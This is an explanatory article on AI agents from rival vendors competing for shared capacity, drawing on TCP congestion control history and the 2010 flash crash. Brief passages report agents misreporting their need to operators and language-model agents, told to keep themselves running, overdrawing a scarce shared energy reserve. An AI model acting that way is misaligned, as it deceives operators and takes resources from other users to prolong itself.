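# Competition among AI agents from different vendors for shared digital resources

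## What it means for agents to compete for shared capacity

Software agents built by different companies now draw on many of the same limited digital resources, including computing power, access to websites, advertising slots, and buyers and sellers in financial markets. Problems arise when the agents' combined demand exceeds what a resource can supply, which can happen even when each agent is serving its own user sensibly.

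Suppose a restaurant has two tables left for Friday at seven, and four people each ask an AI agent to book one. The agents come from OpenAI, Meta, Google and a company called Instinct. All four companies promise agents that handle errands such as dinner reservations, according to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes a report in The Verge. The agents watch the same booking site, and none has any information about the other three.

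It is hard to tell how often agents already compete for shared capacity. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) described trying to book a table at Julius' Castle, a San Francisco restaurant, just as the booking site OpenTable released its reservations. A month of reservations went in about 90 seconds. Barmann doubted that people had made all the bookings but offered no proof. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reported that British restaurants are also struggling with automated booking requests. Other services see little agent activity. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, reported that Uber had counted four rides booked by outside agents in one week, and that DoorDash and Airbnb saw negligible activity. But rides are usually plentiful, so Uber's low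 count is weak evidence about competition for scarce goods such as tables at a fashionable restaurant.

An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the word more narrowly, for a large language model inside software that lets it plan, act, observe the outcome and repeat. The study acknowledges that chess engines and rule-based automation run through similar loops. This section uses the wider meaning because fixed programs and simple learning algorithms were competing for capacity long before language models were.

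An agent's vendor is the company that builds or trains it, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two diners who both use Meta's agent share a vendor but can still compete for the same table.

Shared capacity is a limited resource that several agents use, where one agent's use leaves less for the others. Examples include a restaurant table and the number of requests a website can answer per second. Contention occurs when agents together want more capacity than there is. It isn't necessarily harmful, because agents can take turns. Overload occurs when the requests that actually arrive exceed capacity, so that some fail, some wait, or the whole service slows down.

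Escalation is a feedback loop in which each agent's response to contention makes the contention worse or more expensive. Suppose a site can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 90, but in one second receives 130 and refuses 30. If agents retry each refused request once in the next second, demand falls to 120, then 110, then 100, which the site can handle. If they instead make two new attempts for each refusal, demand rises to 150, then 190, then 270, and keeps climbing even though ordinary demand stays at 90.

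### The commons problem

An agent rarely benefits from holding back its own requests. Suppose an extra request is worth 1 to the sender and causes a delay whose total harm is 2, spread evenly over the five agents sharing the resource. The sender gains 1 and loses 0.4, so it is better off sending. But the same is true for every agent, and when all five send, each gains 1 and loses 2. Each agent gets the full benefit of its own request but shares the harm with the others, a problem known as the tragedy of the commons, a phrase Garrett Hardin made famous in a 1968 article.

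Reid and colleagues describe a digital version in which an organisation gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of API credits, which are units of paid access to another piece of software. No single agent has a reason to conserve them, so the pool runs out well before the reset and every agent's work stalls, even if it used little. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a server shared by five agents, each of which does its own task better with more computing power. Once their combined requests pass a threshold, the server cuts every agent's allocation. On a booking site, surplus requests simply fail, but users can still deprive others of seats by booking ones they don't use. Amanda Signorelli, a restaurant owner quoted by Barmann, says AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five that goes to a party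 of two.

Intelligence does not exempt language models from this logic. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), agents told to keep themselves running for as long as possible preserved a shared energy reserve while it was plentiful but overdrew it once it was scarce. They did this even though all the agents in a given run came from the same model family.

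Reid and colleagues think considerate vendors cannot solve the problem by building agents that take less, because an organisation that configures its agents to respect a shared resource is soon "out-extracted" by others that do not. They do not regard collapse as inevitable, however, and cite Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage commons, which found that people can sustain a shared resource where there is monitoring, enforced quotas and penalties that rise with repeated abuse. These conditions require somebody with the authority to monitor and punish, and a good part of the difficulty is that it is unclear whether anyone has that authority over agents from rival companies.

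### Four ways to divide capacity

When there is too little to go round, an operator has four basic ways to decide who gets it.

- A queue serves requests in order of arrival, as happened with the tables at Julius' Castle.
- A quota caps what each user may take, and some restaurants, according to the booking platform Resy, limit how many reservations an account can make in a week.
- A price admits those who are willing to pay it, and the booking fee that some restaurants now charge is a modest example.
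- Chance picks the winners by lottery, the method of the simulated service in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), which turns away excess requests at random.

Each allocation method changes what agents compete over. A queue favours agents with the fastest software, and pricing favours those with the largest budgets. Quotas and lotteries can be fairer, but only if the operator knows which person each agent acts for. Otherwise, a user with ten accounts gets ten quotas or ten lottery tickets. Operators also can't rely on asking agents how urgently they need the resource because, as Reid and colleagues note, an agent can misreport its need.

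### The chance of overload

An operator may also do nothing and hope that demand evens out. How well that works depends on whether the agents decide independently. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) shows why with a short calculation.

Let N agents share a service that can handle C requests in each round. Each agent sends a request with probability C/N and decides independently of the others. Average demand is then N × C/N = C, exactly what the service can bear. Demand in any single round varies around that average, and the binomial formula gives the probability that it exceeds capacity:

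P(overload) = Σ (N choose k) × (C/N)^k × (1 − C/N)^(N − k), summed over k = C + 1, …, N

"N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k agents out of N. With four agents and room for two, C/N is 1/2, so each agent in effect tosses a fair coin. The four tosses have 16 equally likely outcomes. Exactly three agents send a request in four of these outcomes, and all four agents do in one, so the probability of overload is 5/16, or 31.25%. With three agents and room for one, the same formula gives 7/27, about 26%. Researchers use these figures as a benchmark in experiments with language-model agents.

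The probability C/N is only a reference point. If each of the four agents sent a request with probability 40% instead of 50%, the chance of overload would fall to about 18%, but average demand would drop to 1.6 and more capacity would go unused. Mori and Johnson acknowledge this trade-off.

If the four agents instead act together, as if on a single coin flip, each still sends a request half the time, and average demand is still two requests.

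| Requests in a round | Probability, four independent agents | Probability, four agents acting as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/2 |

The second group sends either four requests or none, so the service is always overloaded or idle. If the service serves up to two requests per round and refuses the rest, independent agents get an average of 1.625 requests through, while agents that act together get 1. Average demand is the same for both groups, so an operator who looked only at that would see no difference between them.

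Real agents will mostly fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, it is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always match. The variance of total demand from N agents, which measures how widely demand swings around its average, is Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where p is the probability that an agent sends a request. The factor in square brackets grows with the number of agents. At a correlation of 0.1, it is 1.3 for four agents and 10.9 for a hundred, so a correlation too weak to notice between two agents can account for most of the variance in a large group's demand.

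Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation directly raises the risk of congestion. It does make overload more frequent with four agents and two places, but not in every case. If a hundred agents each make a request in 10% of rounds, and there is room for ten requests per round, independent agents exceed capacity in about 42% of rounds, usually by a handful of requests. If the agents all act together, overload occurs in only 10% of rounds, but each time a hundred requests arrive at once. The excess, averaged over all rounds, rises from about 1.2 requests to 9. Correlation reliably makes demand more variable, and a service that can absorb a small surplus may not be able to handle a large one.

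Agents can act in unison without communicating. Suppose each agent sees that a service was nearly empty in the last two rounds and infers that it will be empty again. The inference is reasonable for one agent, but if all of them make it, they arrive together and crowd the service. In the next round, they may all stay away. Economists call this the El Farol Bar problem, after a 1994 paper by W. Brian Arthur about people deciding whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it is not full. A shared schedule has the same effect. If a booking site releases its tables at noon, that is the best time for every agent to act.

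### What separate vendors change

A company that runs all the agents on a service can resolve much of this competition itself. It can stagger the agents' requests, give each an allotment, or replace them with a single coordinator agent that serves every user. The exhausted pool of API credits was a problem inside one organisation, which could fix it by changing its settings. When agents belong to different companies, nobody has this authority unless the companies agree to create it, which is why Reid and colleagues classify systems of agents by how much governance the agents share.

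Agents from different companies have no shared objective either. When one firm's agents keep one another from getting resources they need, the firm bears the loss and so has a reason to stop it. But if a Google agent and a Meta agent compete for a restaurant table, Google's customer gains nothing when Meta's customer gets it.

Companies also cannot see inside one another's agents. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) gives the example of a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers may have to share one wireless channel. Each device decides for itself when to transmit, without information about the channel's capacity (C) or the number of devices (N), so it could not follow the C/N rule even if its maker wanted it to. Testing before release does not fill this gap. In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm International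 Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin and two co-authors observed that most safety evaluations took place inside individual laboratories and that no framework required or enabled laboratories to test their agents together.

Agents from different vendors may still behave in correlated ways. They may run on the same underlying model, and their owners may have no way of finding out. Models from different developers also make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study examined answers to questions, not the timing of requests, so it is only indirect evidence that agents will crowd a service at the same moment, but it suggests that agents from different vendors can't be assumed to act independently.

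Hardly anyone deliberately builds a system for rival agents to compete in. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose, but that agents working for different people in one organisation could interact through shared calendars, documents and code. Similarly, agents start competing on a website designed for human customers as soon as those customers send them there.

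In contention, each request has an ordinary purpose and the damage comes from the total, unlike in a deliberate attack, where somebody sends traffic to disable a service. Operators cannot always tell the two apart. *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位 餐飲業者得先整理自己的訂位流程* (曾, 2026), a Taiwanese article that also promotes a booking product, describes an investor whose AI tool sent Resy up to about 200 requests an hour while looking for a table at one New York restaurant. Resy temporarily suspended the account. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) explains that websites also block users' agents because they mistake the agents for scrapers, programs that copy a site's content in bulk.

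The distinction affects which remedy works. Blocking an attacker removes the cause of the trouble. Resy flagged the investor's tool for abnormal activity, but 200 requests an hour is only one every 18 seconds, a tiny load for a large website. If a thousand diners used the same tool, they would send about 56 requests a second, and suspending any one of them would barely reduce the load.

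## The Internet's congestion collapse of 1986 and the rules that followed

In October 1986 the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, two sites 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters that had taken half a second to send now took nearly seven minutes. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes this as the first of a series of "congestion collapses". The Internet then had about 10,000 users, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*.

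The agents in this case were fixed programs that competed for the same network links. Each computer ran software for TCP, the protocol that cuts data into packets and checks that they arrive. The revised version of *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) attributes much of the collapse to how programmers had written this software, rather than to the protocol itself. The obvious way to write it could make a computer respond to a crowded network in exactly the wrong way.

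### How resending fed the collapse

A TCP sender waits for the receiver to acknowledge each packet. If no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. The original specification suggested setting the timer at twice the average round-trip time, which is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement.

That margin is enough on a quiet network. But as a link fills up, packets wait in queues, and round-trip times become longer and more erratic. Jacobson calculated that the suggested timer could cope with loads of at most 30% of capacity. During one collapse the Arpanet, a forerunner of the Internet, was running at 75%, a load at which he expected round-trip times to vary by a factor of sixteen. Above 30%, senders resent packets that were only delayed, which Jacobson compared to "pouring gasoline on a fire". The duplicates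 lengthened the queues, so more timers ran out and senders produced more duplicates.

He described the loop with a short equation. If L(i) is the load on the network in one interval, N is the new traffic and γ is the fraction of the previous load that carries over, including needless copies, then

L(i) = N + γ × L(i − 1)

The load settles at 2N when γ is 0.5, but when γ is 1.1 it grows by more than 10% in every interval, even though the amount of new traffic stays the same. The doubled retries in the previous section escalate in this way, as do retry storms on model services.

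Van Jacobson and Michael Karels changed several parts of the software. The new timer took account of how much round-trip times varied as well as their average. When the same packet failed repeatedly, the sender's wait before each new attempt grew exponentially. Older software opened a connection by sending a batch of packets at once, so a computer on a fast local network could send eight packets to a long-distance line at 200 times the speed the line could carry. Jacobson and Karels replaced this with "slow start", in which the sender begins with one packet and doubles the number in transit with each round trip.

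Slow start also helped the computer that used it. On a test connection that could carry 20 kilobytes per second, the old software delivered 7 and sent some of the data five times. The new software resent nothing and averaged 16 kilobytes per second, counting its slow first two seconds.

### Additive increase and multiplicative decrease

These repairs removed the unnecessary copies. The senders still had to find a speed the link could handle, without knowing its capacity or how many others were using it.

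The rule that Jacobson and Karels adopted sets the size of the "window", the number of packets a sender may have in transit at once. While acknowledgements keep arriving, the window grows by one packet per round trip. When a packet is lost, the sender halves its target window size. Engineers call this rule additive increase and multiplicative decrease. In the 1988 software, the window dropped to a single packet after a loss, climbed quickly to half its former size by slow start, and then resumed growing by one packet per round trip.

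Queues in an overloaded network grow exponentially, so senders must cut their speed at least as quickly. They have to raise it gently because a network takes much longer to recover from saturation than to reach it. They also have to keep trying higher speeds, because if one of two senders sharing a link finishes, half the link lies idle until the other speeds up.

Jacobson admitted that the numbers were partly guesswork. He chose one half because the networks he worked with usually ran at no more than half their capacity, so a loss on a steady connection probably meant that a second sender had just arrived. He thought the increase of one packet was almost certainly too large.

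He and Karels had copied the rule from a talk by Raj Jain of Digital Equipment Corporation. Chiu and Jain (1989) made the mathematical case for it in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*. They assumed that the network sends every user the same one-bit signal showing whether it is overloaded, and that each user then changes its load x to a + bx, with one pair of constants for increases and another for decreases. They asked which constants lead from any starting point to a link that is well used and equally shared. If users have only that signal, they must decrease by multiplication alone, and their increases must include an addition. They reach equal shares fastest when they increase by addition alone.

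For example, suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 100 and start at 70 and 20. Each adds 5 per round until their total exceeds 100, and then both halve their rates. After one round they are at 75 and 25, which exactly fills the link. After the next they are at 80 and 30, which exceeds the capacity, so they drop to 40 and 15. The gap between them has fallen from 50 to 25.

| | Rates when the total exceeds 100 | Rates after halving | Gap | Fairness index |
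|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 70 and 20 | 50 | 0.76 |
| First overload | 80 and 30 | 40 and 15 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Second overload | 65 and 40 | 32.5 and 20 | 12.5 | 0.95 |
| Third overload | 57.5 and 45 | 28.75 and 22.5 | 6.25 | 0.99 |

The last column uses Chiu and Jain's measure of fairness, which is the square of the users' total rate, divided by n times the sum of their squared rates, where n is the number of users. For two senders it is 1 when their shares are equal and 0.5 when one has everything. Adding 5 to both rates brings their ratio closer to 1, because the rates grow while the gap between them stays the same. Halving both rates then halves the gap without changing the ratio. Repeating the two steps moves the senders towards equality, and neither needs information about the other.

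Subtracting the same amount from both rates would not bring them closer together. If the senders at 80 and 30 each cut their rates by 27.5, the total would again fall to 55, but the rates would be 52.5 and 2.5, still 50 apart.

In this simple model, the rule leaves the link only about three-quarters full on average. Real routers hold a queue of waiting packets, which can keep the link busy while a sender pauses. Chiu and Jain's proof also assumes that all users get the same signal at the same time. *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* (Gorinsky and Vin, 2002) calls this a "well-known unrealistic assumption". A full router may drop one sender's packet and let another's through, so the two senders get different signals.

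Jacobson's own test gave a less tidy result than the model. Four computers at the laboratory each sent a one-megabyte file to Berkeley over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second while another got 0.5, and about 6 kilobytes per second of capacity were wasted. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the senders used the whole link. The shares were still unequal, with two transfers getting 8 kilobytes per second and the other two getting 4.5, a difference Jacobson traced to older software on the receiving computers.

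### Senders that do not slow down

The network did not force senders to follow the rule. Suppose the same two senders start at 70 and 20, but the second never halves. At the first overload, the first sender drops from 80 to 40 and the second stays at 30. At the next overload, the first drops from 60 to 30 and the second stays at 50. After 15 rounds, the second sender is at 95 and the first is below 6.

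So a sender gains by ignoring the rule, as long as the other obeys it. If neither slows down, their total rises by 10 every round, and the network discards more and more of what they send.

Jacobson saw part of this problem in 1988. He wrote that software on the senders' computers could keep total traffic within capacity but could not ensure fair shares, because only the routers where traffic converges have enough information. He planned to have routers signal congestion earlier by dropping packets, and expected that a misbehaving sender would lose most of its packets.

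A decade later, Floyd and Fall (1999) warned in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* that traffic without congestion control could cause "extreme unfairness" to TCP users and possibly another collapse. They wanted routers to identify the largest unresponsive senders and restrict them when links were congested. In the version they submitted in 1998, they wrote that it was no longer possible to rely on every developer to include congestion control in an application.

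The collapse they feared can happen without any needless resending. Suppose a video stream crosses a shared link of 1.5 megabits per second at a constant 1.4, on its way to a receiver whose own connection carries only 0.128. Routers discard more than 90% of the stream, but only after it has crossed the shared link. A TCP sender on that link slows to the remaining 0.1. The link is full, but only about 15% of its capacity carries data that reaches a receiver. In her 1999 talk *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet*, Sally Floyd named congestion control by the sender as one remedy, along with penalties at the router for senders that don't use it. She also noted that people who keep pressing "Reload" in a web browser repeat the mistake of the old TCP timers.

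In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues asked how badly the Internet would perform if every sender were selfish. They treated TCP as a game in which each sender adjusts its own behaviour to get as much data through as it can. They looked for Nash equilibria, situations in which no sender can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and examined how well the network works in those situations.

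The answer depended on details that seem unrelated to selfishness, such as how quickly TCP recovered from lost packets. With an older version of TCP called Reno, and routers that drop packets only when their queue is full, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. Reno recovered slowly when several packets were lost together, so an aggressive sender was slowed by the losses it caused. Newer versions recover quickly, which helps honest users but also reduces the penalty for aggression. With those versions, the equilibria were very inefficient.

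Akella and colleagues found that a lightweight check in the router could restore efficiency. The check built on a scheme called CHOKe, in which the router compares an arriving packet with one picked at random from its queue and drops both if they come from the same sender. The senders who fill most of the queue therefore lose the most packets, even though the router keeps no records.

### BBR against older algorithms

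Such cheating did not become widespread. According to *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet* (Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2020), most designers kept to a norm called TCP-friendliness for more than twenty years. Under that norm, a new kind of sender should take no more capacity than an ordinary TCP connection would in the same circumstances. The norm weakened when large companies started using algorithms designed to fix faults in the old ones.

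Reno and CUBIC (the default algorithm in Linux) speed up until a router's queue overflows and packets are lost. Many routers have very large queues, so everyone's packets may wait a long time before that happens, which is a nuisance in video calls and games. To avoid this delay, Google's BBR estimates the speed of the slowest link on the path and the round-trip time without queues, and aims to send at that link's speed. It mostly disregards packet loss. Google uses BBR for YouTube and many other services, and Netflix also uses it.

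BBR's designers meant it to coexist with ordinary TCP. But Brown and colleagues reported that several research groups had found a single BBR connection taking 35–40% of a link when competing with as many as 16 CUBIC connections. An equal share among 17 would be about 6%. Ranysha Ware and colleagues modelled the competition in 2019 and also found that BBR took more than its fair share from older algorithms.

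A CUBIC sender slows down when it loses a packet, while a BBR sender facing the same loss largely carries on, and both are following their own rules. *Contracts* (2025) argues that which signals an algorithm uses and how sharply it responds to them determine how fairly it shares a network. Designers may never have chosen these explicitly. Testing one algorithm alone would not reveal the problem, since senders that all respond in the same way can share a link quite evenly.

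Real traffic showed the same dependence on the competing algorithm. *An Empirical View on Content Provider Fairness* (2019) compared traffic from six large content providers with connections in a test network, under conditions like those of a home user. Whether a connection got a fair share depended largely on which algorithms were competing, CUBIC or BBR, and on network features such as queue length.

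Conversely, an algorithm that slows down as soon as delays rise gets less of a shared link than one that waits for packet loss. *TCP ROCCET* (2025), which introduces a gentler variant of CUBIC for mobile networks, found that the variant always got less than 30% of the link against a connection running BBRv3, the third version of BBR. With long queues, its share against ordinary CUBIC was even smaller. Designers therefore have reason to make an algorithm somewhat aggressive so that it gets a workable share alongside existing ones.

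Later versions of BBR fixed some faults. Several connections using the first version caused steady packet loss when they shared a link with a short queue, and Google's developers corrected this. *TCP ROCCET* also found that two BBRv3 connections divide a link almost equally. However, the first version caused trouble mainly when it competed with other algorithms, which this result does not cover.

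### Isolation by the network

Arguably, none of this matters much any more. If routers give each user a separate share, an aggressive sender can only crowd out its owner's other traffic. One method, fair queueing, keeps each sender's packets in a separate queue and serves the queues in turn. In the earlier example, the sender that never halves would get at most 50, however fast it sent, as long as the other sender wanted its half.

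Equal shares for every connection would have the same weakness as quotas for every account, since a person could get a larger total share by opening more connections. In 2020, Brown and colleagues proposed attaching shares to customers' contracts for network access. Suppose a customer's contract has a weight of 10, and 70% of the customer's traffic leaves the provider's network through one exit. The customer's traffic then has a weight of 7 at that exit. If the exit is congested and the only other traffic there has a weight of 14, the customer gets a third of the capacity, whichever algorithm the customer's software uses.

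The network did not yet work as proposed. Three years later, an overlapping group, Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023), suggested in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* that commercial networks had largely solved the problem by other means. They hypothesized that competition between congestion control algorithms (CCAs) rarely determines how much capacity a connection gets.

Two congestion control algorithms compete only if long transfers share a queue at a link too slow for both. According to the paper, Internet providers have made that uncommon by limiting customers to the speed they pay for, keeping each customer's traffic separate and adding capacity before links fill up. Many keep the links between networks below 60–70% of capacity. Most transfers are also too short for congestion control to affect them. Video accounts for most of the data, but each stream needs a limited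 amount of bandwidth, and even the most demanding game streaming uses 20–30 megabits per second.

The measurements behind the hypothesis are thin. Brown and colleagues examined 9,894 speed tests from June 2023 and set aside 5,761 because they had too few data points. Of the other 4,133, they excluded 4,008 in which the application or the receiving computer had limited the speed, and 90 that seemed to have used a mobile network. Competition was a likely explanation for changes in speed in only the remaining 35. This fits the hypothesis, but more than half of the tests were excluded before the analysis. Brown and colleagues said that such data could not settle the matter, and proposed sending test traffic that varies its speed to see whether other traffic responds.

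They also acknowledged that two large software updates in the same home can still compete, and that the question remains open for very slow connections in poor or rural areas.

Isolation does not prevent overload either. Thousands of short transfers can overload a link, and none of them lasts long enough to adjust its speed. In 2014 Netflix's traffic overwhelmed the links that carried it to customers of Comcast, an American Internet provider. Each video stream needs only limited bandwidth, so no change to the streams' algorithms would have solved the problem. The companies ended the dispute with a commercial agreement and more capacity. Agents' requests to a booking site resemble short transfers more than a long download, so a rule that adjusts the speed of each connection would do little to prevent overload.

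### What RFC 9743 asks of new algorithms

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, updated its guidance in March 2025 with RFC 9743, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, edited by Duke and Fairhurst. The document calls for assessing the damage a new algorithm might do, rather than requiring it to treat Reno or CUBIC exactly as those two treat each other.

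- In extreme and lasting congestion, a sender should stop, or fall back to one packet per round trip and then wait exponentially longer between packets.
- Designers must test the algorithm against the standard ones, and look at added delay and packet loss as well as unequal shares.
- They must assess whether it could starve other senders, and confirm that a sender backs off when it receives no feedback at all.
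- They must consider how short and long transfers affect each other.
- They should explore what happens when some senders, receivers or routers break the rules.

The emphasis on harm follows *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019), which argues that harm is a more practical test than fairness or friendliness. A new sender can take an equal share of a link and still ruin someone's video call by filling the queue. Comparing speeds would not reveal this problem.

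RFC 9743 sets no numerical limit for acceptable harm in most cases and leaves the judgement to the IETF's members. It says that an experimental algorithm should not be a default setting, and that anyone who uses one should measure its effects and be able to switch it off. This is sensible advice for any agent that shares capacity with strangers, but the IETF cannot enforce it, and Duke and Fairhurst concede that developers do not wait for the IETF's approval. CUBIC's inventors published the algorithm in 2008, and a significant fraction of the Internet's TCP connections used it before anyone submitted a description to the IETF in 2015. It became a proposed standard in 2023. Google added another algorithm, BBR, to Linux in 2016, two years before describing it in an IETF draft.

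*Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, by Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, goes further, calling the present situation "a Wild West" and arguing that a connection's speed should not depend on which algorithm its owner picks. The network would then be responsible for isolating connections from one another, and designers would not have to consider other users' traffic.

### Why the fix of 1988 spread

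Jacobson and Karels had advantages that later reformers lacked. The Internet of the late 1980s was small and ran on few operating systems, some of which shared networking code. Jacobson and Karels put their changes into Berkeley Unix, the source of Sun Microsystems' TCP software, so one set of changes could reach computers from more than one vendor. Slow start and the halving rule were also small changes, each about three lines of code.

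Jacobson's rules also relied on a signal that already existed, lost packets, which any sender could detect. Digital Equipment's version of the scheme needed a new bit in every packet and a change to every router. On most paths, less than 1% of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a loss nearly always meant that a queue had overflowed. A refused request can similarly signal congestion to an agent that calls a model service.

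The package's better timer and slow start made a computer's own transfers faster, even if nobody else changed anything. Only the halving required a sender to give something up for others, and it came in the same software as the other two. A user who wanted to remove the halving but keep the rest would have had to rewrite the operating system's networking code, which few people could do. Companies such as Google can, and because so many servers run Linux, shared code now also spreads alternatives to the common rule.

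## The flash crash of 2010 and the trading halts that followed

During the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. Shares in a few large companies briefly traded at one cent. Like the Internet's congestion collapse, the crash involved fixed programs from many owners, and most of the programs did what their designers intended.

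The programs competed for liquidity, the ability to buy or sell promptly without moving the price much. In an electronic market, sellers get liquidity from other traders' standing orders to buy. A large sale uses up the orders at the best price, and the next seller has to accept a lower price unless new buyers arrive. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) points out that no trader in the market where the crash began had a duty to keep buying.

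That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. The E-mini traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and its price usually moved slightly before the prices of the companies' shares.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

On 30 September 2010, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share trading, released a joint report, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that traces the crash almost second by second. Bad news from Europe had already made the day volatile, and by 2:30 p.m. (all times are Eastern) standing orders to buy the E-mini had fallen by more than half since the morning.

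| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:41 | Fast traders and other buyers absorb the sales; the fast traders' net purchases reach about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders account for 49% of all trading, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
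| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices steady, and the E-mini soon begins to rise |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall |

The fund company owned shares and wanted protection against a further fall in the market. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of the same size, the company had used people as well as programs that took price and time into account, and the sale had taken more than five hours.

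The fast traders, also called high-frequency traders, were firms whose programs bought and sold continually and rarely held much for long. They bought at first, but started selling too once they had as many contracts as they were willing to hold. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The staff called this "hot potato" trading, in which contracts moved quickly from firm to firm but hardly anyone was willing to keep them.

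The exchange's five-second pause was triggered automatically when stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level, were about to push the E-mini outside a permitted range. The range was six index points in either direction, a little over half a percent at the day's low. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none. It then set a single opening price by auction, as it did each morning. The auction gave buyers time to return and let their orders accumulate, whereas continuous trading would have filled them one at a time.

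The pause did not cover shares, which traded on many competing exchanges. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading after large price moves, which can be a sign of faulty data, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Meanwhile, small investors' stop orders kept triggering sales. Some of these sales were matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy at a cent that market makers had entered only to meet a duty to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

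### How resale sped up the selling

The 9% rule was meant to limit the program's effect on the price by tying its sales to trading volume, since a busy market can usually absorb more selling than a quiet one. But volume includes resales. If one fast trader buys a contract and sells it to a second, who sells it to a third, the market records three trades even though nobody has yet agreed to hold the contract for long.

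Let V(t) be the number of contracts that trade in minute t, B the trading that would have taken place anyway, and m the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, including the sale itself. The program sells 0.09 × V(t − 1), so

V(t) = B + 0.09 × m × V(t − 1)

This has the same form as Jacobson's equation for a congested network, with resales in place of needless copies. Suppose B is 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract trades once, volume settles at about 11,000 a minute and the program sells about 990. If each trades six times, volume settles at about 21,700 and the program sells nearly 2,000. If each trades more than about eleven times, volume and selling both keep growing until the program finishes.

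The model leaves out prices, and nobody can calculate m from the trading records, because they don't show which resales the program caused. Background trading was also heavy that day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that E-mini volume was more than double its average over the previous three days. The loop made the program sell faster as buyers were disappearing, but the evidence does not show that it reached the runaway stage.

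The loop would have been weaker if the program's rule had included price. A program that sold more slowly as the price fell would have responded to the shortage of buyers, much as a TCP sender slows down when packets are lost.

### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the attention given to this one seller. The seller's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and it made less than 5% of sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of its orders went through while prices were rising. CME Group also stressed that the sale was a legitimate hedge and that other traders could not see its total size.

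These figures are compatible with the official account. The staff found that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, which leaves 40,000, or 53%, for afterwards. The 5% share is below the program's 9% target, but some shortfall is expected when volume is climbing, because the program based its sales on the previous minute's lower volume.

A share of the day's total volume of 5.7 million contracts also understates the seller's importance, since much of that volume was resale. Kirilenko and colleagues separated out traders who ended the day as large net buyers or sellers, probably mostly long-term investors. During the fall, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The fund company's program sold about 35,000, roughly equal to that difference. This does not prove that prices would have held without the program, because other investors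 might have behaved differently.

CME Group's point about the recovery is stronger. The program sold more contracts after the pause than before it, and prices rose anyway. So a sale of this size could cause a crash only if buyers were also scarce.

The fast traders' part in that shortage is harder to judge. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts, and classed 16 as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour over the three days before the crash. These traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Together, the two groups could absorb only a fraction of the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers.

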